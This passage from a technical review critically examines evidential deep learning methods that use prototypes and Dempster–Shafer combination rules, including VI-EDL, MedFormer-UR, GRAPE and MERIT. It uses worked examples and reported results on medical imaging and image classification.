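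The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true tumour, divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the scores Denœux reports. In the fusion networks, each type of scan has its own feature extractor and prototype layer, and a final step combines their outputs.

| Task | Ordinary network | With prototype layer | With fusion |
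|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma, 2022 study of 173 patients | 0.753 | 0.846 | not tested |
| Lymphoma, 2025 study | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| Brain tumours, 570 test cases | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |

The benefit of the prototype layer varies widely. In the 2022 study it also beat three stronger networks, the best of which scored 0.825. In the 2025 study an ensemble of ordinary networks reached 0.802, almost the same as the prototype layer. On brain tumours the layer alone made almost no difference, and the improvement came with fusion. Some of that improvement may be due to the separate feature extractors, which make the network larger.

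Calibration also improved in the 2025 lymphoma study. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.056 for the ordinary network to 0.050 with the prototype layer and 0.045 with fusion. The ensemble's gap was 0.063.

The fusion step can also be interpreted, because it learns a reliability r for each type of scan and each class. It changes a plausibility p to 1 − r + r × p, so a scan with r = 0 for every class makes them all fully plausible and has no influence. For swelling around a brain tumour, the network learned a reliability of 0.96 for T1 MRI scans with a contrast agent and 0.16 for plain T1 scans. If both scans give swelling a plausibility of 0.1, the adjusted values are 0.14 and 0.86, so only the scan with contrast can come close to ruling out swelling. Denœux notes that the learned values agree with medical knowledge. However, they describe each type of scan in general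 and do not identify which prototypes influenced the result for a particular voxel.

*Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction* (Ruan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. One network processed measurements, treatments and other structured data, and another processed clinical notes from the first 24 hours. Each network had 20 prototypes, and Dempster's rule combined the two outputs. Compared with the best existing method, the squared error of the predicted probabilities fell by 26.8 percent for deaths and 15.1 percent for stays of more than seven days. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose by only about 1 percent for each outcome.

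### What to do with conflict

Dempster's rule can give unreasonable results when sources disagree strongly. In Lotfi Zadeh's example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. The rule gives meningitis a mass of 1, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

In 1987, Ronald Yager proposed a rule that uses the same products but moves the conflict to "any class" instead of dividing by 1 − κ. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) argues that this rule also suits gradient-based training. The table compares the two rules for one source that supports A and one that supports B.

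| Supports | Dempster: A, B, any | Yager: A, B, any | Missing + conflict under Yager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10 + 0.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.93 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.93 | 0.931 + 0.001 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.005 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.0001 + 0.98 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.09, 0.91, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.00001 + 0.99 |

Between the last two rows, one support rises by only 0.009, but under Dempster's rule the belief in B rises from 0.50 to 0.91, because dividing by a very small 1 − κ magnifies small changes. This also affects training, which depends on the gradient, or how much the output changes for a small change in the input. The gradient of Dempster's rule contains the factor 1/(1 − κ)². In Sulc's example of two opposed sources, the numerator shrinks as well, so the largest gradient grows as 1/(1 − κ), from 1.33 when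 κ is 0.25 to about 5,000 when κ is 0.9998. With Yager's rule, the largest gradient never exceeds 1.

Yager's rule also lets an interface show missing evidence and conflict as separate reasons for unassigned belief. For two sources, the mass on "any class" is the product of their unassigned masses, which represents missing evidence, plus κ, which represents conflict.

Sulc tested this in networks that drew evidence from three small linear layers, called heads, rather than from prototypes. The heads all read the same feature vector, and each converted its evidence into masses with the standard evidential network's formula. With three heads, the sum of two terms is no longer enough to separate the causes, because the unassigned mass from the first two heads already includes their conflict. To separate them, an interface would have to record the conflict at every step.

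To test whether unassigned mass tracks human uncertainty, Sulc used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each CIFAR-10 test image. The networks were trained only on the standard labels. On the 10 percent of images that people disagreed about most, the unassigned mass averaged 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's. The two rules ranked images by human disagreement almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.278 and 0.263. Sulc concludes that only Yager's value can be read directly as an amount of ignorance. This conclusion is doubtful because even Yager's value, about 4 percent, is very small for the most disputed images, and disagreement about a blurred picture is closer to class overlap than to ignorance.

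The instability did little harm in these experiments. A version with Dempster's rule and a lower limit on 1 − κ reached 94.26 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.33 percent for Yager's rule. The Dempster version was better at detecting out-of-distribution images, with an average AUROC of 0.912 against 0.860. Conflict between the heads averaged 0.022, far from the region where the gradients explode, and Sulc capped the size of the gradients for all methods.

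The result of Yager's rule depends on the order in which sources are combined, a drawback that would matter more for prototypes. Suppose two prototypes support A and one supports B, each with belief 0.9. The final belief in A is 0.83 in the order A, B, A, but 0.10 in the order A, A, B, because the last prototype turns most of the earlier belief into conflict. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in either order. Changing the order of Sulc's three heads did not change the predicted class of any CIFAR-10 test image, but those heads rarely disagreed.

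### Retrieving real neighbours

A network can also use stored images as evidence instead of learned prototypes. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, set aside a collection of images. For each new image, their method finds the nearest stored images in latent space and uses Dempster's rule to combine the network's predictions for them. It uses the result only to mark the network's prediction for the new image as certain or uncertain, and the class still comes from the ordinary classifier.

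Gharoun and colleagues report that the method led to substantially fewer confident errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a fixed entropy threshold. Using more than a few neighbours changed the results little. The user can inspect the images that determined the mark, which makes the decision easier to audit. These images show why the method marked a prediction as trustworthy, but they don't show why the classifier chose that class.

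Even an unfamiliar image has nearest neighbours, though they may all be far away. If a method combined only the neighbours' class probabilities, which add up to 1, it would leave no mass for "any class". Five neighbours that each give the same class a probability of 0.8 would then combine to give it 0.999. A method meant to detect unfamiliar images therefore has to use the distances as well.

### The limits of distance as evidence

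As in a Posterior Network, an unfamiliar input leaves belief unassigned only if the feature extractor keeps it far from familiar ones. The amount left unassigned also depends on the learned value of γ. At a squared distance of 3, a prototype with β = 1 gives a support of 0.05 when γ is 1 and 0.74 when γ is 0.1. Training on known classes does not directly test which value is right for unfamiliar inputs. The formula also does not include the number of training examples near a prototype.

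A classifier can output a mass function without linking it to stored examples. Denoeux (2023), in *Introduction to the evclass package*, points out that logistic regression and ordinary networks with a softmax layer can also be interpreted as evidential classifiers. The prototype layer differs because it uses the distance between the input and each prototype.

Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, but prototypes come from the same training set, and the network compares all of them with one feature vector. Five identical prototypes with a support of 0.4 each combine to a belief of 0.92, though they contain no more information than one. Training can compensate by lowering their β values, but then each prototype's support can be interpreted only together with the others. The same concern applies to the intensive-care network, since clinical notes may discuss test results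 that are also in the structured data. Gharoun and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds in practice, but they cite experiments in which the rule worked well anyway.

In Sulc's network, a learned discount was supposed to reduce the influence of unreliable heads. When Sulc added strong noise to one head's features, that head's weight fell only to 0.99995, a change with no practical effect. Sulc suggests that heads with truly separate inputs would be a fairer test.

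Many weak matches can also greatly reduce the mass on "any class", which represents ignorance. With two classes and ten prototypes per class, a support of 0.002 from each prototype leaves 96 percent of the mass on "any class". With 200 classes and ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet for birds, the same supports leave 20 percent. The input is equally unlike every prototype in both cases, so this mass is not comparable between networks of different sizes.

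Denœux's original design could be easier to interpret when the inputs were a few measurements, because each coordinate of a prototype was then one of them, such as petal length. In a deep network, the coordinates have no such meaning. The layer also has no projection step, so showing the nearest training example would leave the gap that Koulogeorge and colleagues found in language models. Projection could close that gap, but it would change the distances and therefore the masses, and a viewer could still misread the image.

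## Dirichlet evidence computed from prototype similarity

A prototype classifier can keep the formulas of the standard evidential network, rather than combining masses as Denœux's network does, and change only where the evidence comes from. A class then receives evidence when the input resembles that class's prototype. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier of this kind called VI-EDL. It combines a new training loss with a prototype layer, both meant to stop the evidence from growing without limit.

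### The training objective of VI-EDL

Tang and colleagues treat the class probabilities p of an image as an unknown quantity with a Dirichlet prior, whose parameters are λ_k. If someone could count e_k observations of each class in the image, Bayes' rule would give a Dirichlet distribution with parameters e_k + λ_k. Nobody can count such observations, so a network has to predict them. Variational inference, a standard way to train such an approximation, maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct label y:

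log P(y) ≥ E[log P(y | p)] − KL(predicted Dirichlet ‖ prior)

The first term rewards predictions that fit the label. Tang and colleagues assume that labels are normally distributed around p, which turns this term into the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, including its variance part. The second term is a KL penalty. Unlike Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, it includes the correct class, so it also penalizes very high evidence for that class. The training loss is the squared error plus β times the KL penalty.

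The evidence that minimises the loss depends strongly on β. The table shows this evidence for an image treated in isolation whose label is always the same, with ten classes and λ_k = 1.

| β | Best evidence for the correct class | Its probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

The evidence is now finite, but β sets its size regardless of the number of training examples, as with the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed. The paper gives β as 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in one place and gives a search range of 0.01 to 0.1 in another, so it is unclear which row is closest to the published experiments.

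### What the generalisation bound says about adding one

The standard method adds 1 to the evidence value for each class k, and Chen and colleagues obtained better results by making this added number, λ_k, adjustable. Tang and colleagues argue that 1 is the best choice in theory. They prove an upper limit on how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data, and this limit rises with the sum of the λ_k. They require every λ_k to be at least 1, because smaller values produce a prior that concentrates at the corners and edges of the triangle. The limit is therefore lowest when every λ_k is 1.

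This result depends on the requirement. If all λ_k are equal, the formula for the limit keeps falling as they drop below 1, although the proof does not cover that range. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer 1 to the smaller values that Chen and colleagues allowed.

Even above 1, the conclusion depends on how Tang and colleagues cap the evidence. They assume a minimum vacuity μ, which limits the total evidence to

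M = (λ_1 + … + λ_K) × (1/μ − 1)

The limit rises because, with μ fixed, a larger prior permits more evidence. If M were fixed instead, a larger prior would lower the limit slightly. This second case arguably describes VI-EDL better, because its prototype layer caps the evidence at an amount that does not depend on λ. The theorem also concerns the training loss, and a low loss does not show that the vacuity is right.

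### A prototype layer with a ceiling

VI-EDL has one prototype per class, a learned vector r_k that the network compares with the feature vector x of the whole image. The evidence for class k is

e_k = softplus(γ × (cos(x, r_k) − m))

The network learns the margin m, which is the similarity at which evidence starts to grow noticeably, and the scale γ, which sets how quickly it grows. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ × (1 − m)).

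Suppose that γ is 20, m is 0.5, and an image has cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with three prototypes.

1. Subtracting the margin and multiplying by 20 gives 8, 2 and −8.
2. Softplus turns these into evidence of 8.00, 2.13 and 0.0003.
3. Adding 1 gives Dirichlet parameters of 9.00, 3.13 and 1.00, with a sum S of 13.13.
4. The class probabilities are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.08, and the vacuity is 3/13.13, or 0.23.

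In this network, an image can give each class at most 10 units of evidence. An image whose cosine similarities to the prototypes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0 produces almost no evidence, so its vacuity is above 0.99.

The cosine also ignores the length of the feature vector. If an ordinary linear layer produced the values 8, 2 and −8, doubling the vector's length would double them and lower the vacuity from 0.23 to 0.13, even though the image's relative resemblance to each class had not changed. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happens with medical images, where differences in staining can produce unusually large features. They support this by comparing three sample images.

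The ceiling is fixed only once training ends, because the network can learn a larger γ until then. The layer also does not make the prototypes understandable. VI-EDL uses a single vector to represent everything that distinguishes a class, and does not project it onto training images. The evidence comes from similarity to this prototype, but users have no image showing what it represents.

### Results of VI-EDL

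Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on BloodMNIST, which contains microscope images of eight types of blood cells. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. F-EDL is a 2025 variant that replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Original evidential | Re-EDL | F-EDL | Ensemble | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
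| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 80.4 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, flowers | 82.2 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 82.6 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Blood cells, bowel tissue | 31.3 | 57.3 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| Blood cells, kidney cells | 43.0 | 59.9 | 53.3 | 59.7 | 76.3 |
| Blood cells, abdominal scans | 15.3 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 77.5 |

VI-EDL has the highest score in every row, with a wide margin on the medical images and a very small one on CIFAR-100. However, at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 65.6 percent of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 57.7 percent for Re-EDL. The original evidential network scored far below 50 on the blood cells, which means it usually assigned more evidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

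Another experiment added rain or fog to 1,000 driving scenes. VI-EDL's average vacuity rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while Re-EDL's rose only from 0.23 to 0.26. The larger increase suggests that VI-EDL better separates the altered scenes from the originals, but the paper does not report how much the two groups' scores overlap.

Removing each part of the method shows that both contribute. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

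| KL penalty on all classes | Prototype layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 66.9 | 33.3 |
| no | yes | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| yes | no | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| yes | yes | 92.3 | 93.6 |

The version without either part had an accuracy of 66.9 percent, which is very low for this network and dataset. It had evidently not learned the task well, so some of the improvement in detection may come from better training in general. The original evidential network also reached only 82.0 percent in these tests, whereas Chen and colleagues had obtained 88.5 percent with it.

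### When high similarity means ambiguity

The same formulas can also have the opposite meaning. *Prototype-based Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification for Cross-modal Retrieval* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that find videos matching a text, or texts matching a video. Some items match too many others. A fast-paced video that shows people talking, a shadow and a cave matches texts about all three, while a video with a single scene of people talking has only one subject.

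Their method learns K prototypes for videos and K for texts, each meant to represent one subject. It compares an item with the prototypes of the other kind, turns the similarities into evidence, and computes S in the usual way. It then defines uncertainty as

u = 1 − K/S

which is 1 minus the vacuity. Li and colleagues want an item with similarities of 0.8 to all of four prototypes to count as more uncertain than one with similarities of 0.2, although softmax gives the same probabilities for both. If the evidence were ten times the similarity, the results would be as follows.

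| Similarity to each of four prototypes | S | Vacuity | Uncertainty of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

VI-EDL would assign lower uncertainty to the first item. Both readings are valid because the two systems perform different tasks. A classifier's prototypes represent competing answers, so a lack of similarity to all of them suggests an unfamiliar input. In retrieval, an item that resembles many subjects is a likely source of false matches. A user therefore has to know which formula produced an uncertainty of 0.89 to interpret it.

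Total evidence is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. The evidence vectors (8, 8, 8, 8) and (32, 0, 0, 0) give the same u, even though the second supports only one subject. Dissonance, a measure of conflicting evidence used in subjective logic, is 0.89 for the first and 0 for the second.

Training makes an item's u follow its average similarity to the items of the other kind in the same batch. The system then lowers the ranking of items with a high u. On MSR-VTT, a collection of online videos, the share of searches whose first result was correct rose from 45.6 to 48.5 percent for text queries and from 45.2 to 48.3 percent for video queries. On DiDeMo, another video collection, this share rose from 47.0 to 48.6 percent for text queries, but the share with the correct video among the first ten results fell from 86.1 to 84.5 percent. The gains show that u is useful for ranking, but not that it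 measures ambiguity as a person would judge it.

### MedFormer-UR: two outputs from separate parts

Medical systems increasingly present prototypes and uncertainty together, which can make it seem that one explains the other. *MEDFORMER-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) adds both to a vision transformer for medical images.

The uncertainty comes from a small network that takes each token, the feature vector of one image region, and outputs evidence for every class. The usual formula converts this evidence into a vacuity for each token, and the image's vacuity is the average over all tokens. The system uses both the token and image vacuities to control an optional correction to the features. With two classes and 2 units of total evidence, a token has a vacuity of 0.5, which halves its correction. If the image's vacuity is also 0.5 and the gate strength is 0.8, the correction is also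 multiplied by 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves 30 percent of the original correction.

After computing the vacuity, the system compares the final tokens with several prototypes per class, combines the similarities into one logit for each class, and applies softmax to get the probabilities. The vacuity changes the features, so it can affect the prototype matches. The matches have no effect on the vacuity, so deleting a prototype from the trained network could change the class probabilities but not the vacuity.

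Sibhai and colleagues say that prototypes help reduce confident predictions when no strong match exists. The formula does not ensure this, because softmax gives the same output when all similarities fall by the same amount.

The word "evidence" is also doubtful here. The training loss has terms for classification, the correction mask and the prototypes, but none that compares the Dirichlet distribution with the correct label. The rest of the network uses only a token's total evidence, so swapping the token's evidence for "benign" and "malignant" would not affect it. Training therefore does not teach the network to assign evidence to the right class.

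The two outputs are also separated in the published illustrations. Sibhai and colleagues made the uncertainty maps with a gate strength of 0.7 but ran the prototype comparisons on a version without uncertainty routing. The maps and the matched prototypes therefore explain different computations, even when the reader sees them as two views of one system.

The gate's effect on mammograms was irregular. The table shows accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy).

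| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 61.9 | 0.184 |
| Gate strength 0 | 68.8 | 0.117 |
| Gate strength 0.7 | 65.6 | 0.088 |
| Gate strength 0.8 | 67.6 | 0.069 |
| Gate strength 0.9 | 67.2 | 0.228 |
| Gate strength 1 | 68.5 | 0.127 |

Sibhai and colleagues conclude that intermediate strengths work best. But the error more than triples between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 is the best of 15 settings, so chance may explain much of its advantage. All these figures are also averages over 20 runs with randomly disabled units, a separate way of estimating uncertainty, so we cannot tell from them how good the evidence is on its own.

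### GRAPE: disagreement among prototypes

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) computes uncertainty from prototypes without using Dirichlet evidence. Its chest X-ray classifier has 100 prototypes for each medical finding, such as active tuberculosis. The uncertainty of a finding at each location in the image is the variance of the similarities between that location and the finding's prototypes.

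Variance measures disagreement among the similarities, which differs from a lack of evidence. If a finding had four prototypes with similarities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance would be 0.12, even though the image might clearly show one typical appearance of the disease. If all four similarities were 0.1, the variance would be 0 although nothing matched, so the prediction for an unfamiliar image could appear perfectly certain.

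The variance does not enter the class scores. It can optionally be used in a safety check that runs when a doctor draws a box around a finding to correct the system. The check compares the average prototype similarity of each finding inside the box and gives a warning if a finding other than the doctor's clearly dominates. The warning can be cancelled if the similarities to the prototypes of the doctor's finding vary too much.

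Khanbayov and colleagues tested this by giving boxes the wrong label. Without the variance, the check caught 88 to 89 percent of the wrong labels and gave false warnings for 21.7 percent of the correct ones. Adding the variance reduced false warnings to 16.4 percent, but also reduced the share of wrong labels caught to 85.1 percent. A stricter setting reduced false warnings to 3.4 percent but caught only 44.5 percent of the wrong labels. Khanbayov and colleagues chose the variance threshold on the same images they used for the test.

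### MERIT: evidence from regions, without prototypes

*MERIT* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) uses evidence to explain how a network determines the stage of liver fibrosis, or scarring, from MRI scans. It has no prototypes. It cuts the liver region into nine overlapping patches, and one network computes evidence from each patch while another computes evidence from the whole region. The system adds up the patch evidence, then combines the total with the whole-region evidence using a formula equivalent to Dempster's rule.

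This makes it possible to trace the uncertainty to parts of the image. Suppose two stages are equally common and only two patches provide evidence. One patch provides 6 units for stage A, and the other provides 2 units for stage B. The whole region provides 2 units for A.

| Patches used | Belief in A | Belief in B | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Without the patch that supports A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

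Removing the patch changes both the preferred stage and the amount of unassigned belief, and the formulas give the exact size of each change. However, the explanation shows only where the evidence came from, not what the scan resembled there.

Adding the evidence also assumes that each patch contributes new information. With Liu and colleagues' patch sizes, the center of the liver region lies in all nine patches, so a single sign of disease there could count nine times.

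In their tests, MERIT recognised cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, with 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for softmax. Its calibration error was 0.100, lower than softmax's 0.238 but higher than the 0.050 of a variational inference method.

### Testing prototypes and vacuity together

To test whether the same prototype matches explain both the prediction and the uncertainty, one has to alter a match and measure both outputs. Researchers usually apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency only to the score or probability of a class. The three-class VI-EDL example shows what results a joint test should produce.

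| Change to the matches | Class probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.23 |
| First cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.41 |
| First prototype gives no evidence | 0.20, 0.61, 0.20 | 0.59 |
| First and second cosines trade places | 0.24, 0.69, 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the last row, the prediction changes but the vacuity does not. This check is useful because a test that only removed matches could not show whether vacuity depends on total evidence or rises whenever the prediction changes.

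Altering numbers inside the network tests only whether the displayed matches are used to calculate both the probabilities and the vacuity. VI-EDL would pass by construction, and MedFormer-UR would fail because its vacuity does not depend on the prototypes. A stronger test would remove the part of the image that an explanation links to a prototype, or replace it with the same part from another class, and compare the new probabilities and vacuity with those predicted from the explanation.

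As in other deletion tests, damage to the image could distort the result, because it could raise the vacuity even if the explanation pointed to the wrong part. Changing an unrelated area of the same size would serve as a control, and using the computer-generated FunnyBirds images would avoid most of the damage.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Sibhai and colleagues report a test of this kind. A comparison that replaces VI-EDL's whole prototype layer shows that the layer improves performance, but it does not alter a single match. Khanbayov and colleagues removed and restored pixels in the order given by GRAPE's similarity maps, but they recorded only the class probability. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the area under the probability curve was 0.954. A low value would indicate that those pixels mattered. GRAPE's predecessor scored 0.923, and they do not claim that either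 system's maps are more faithful.
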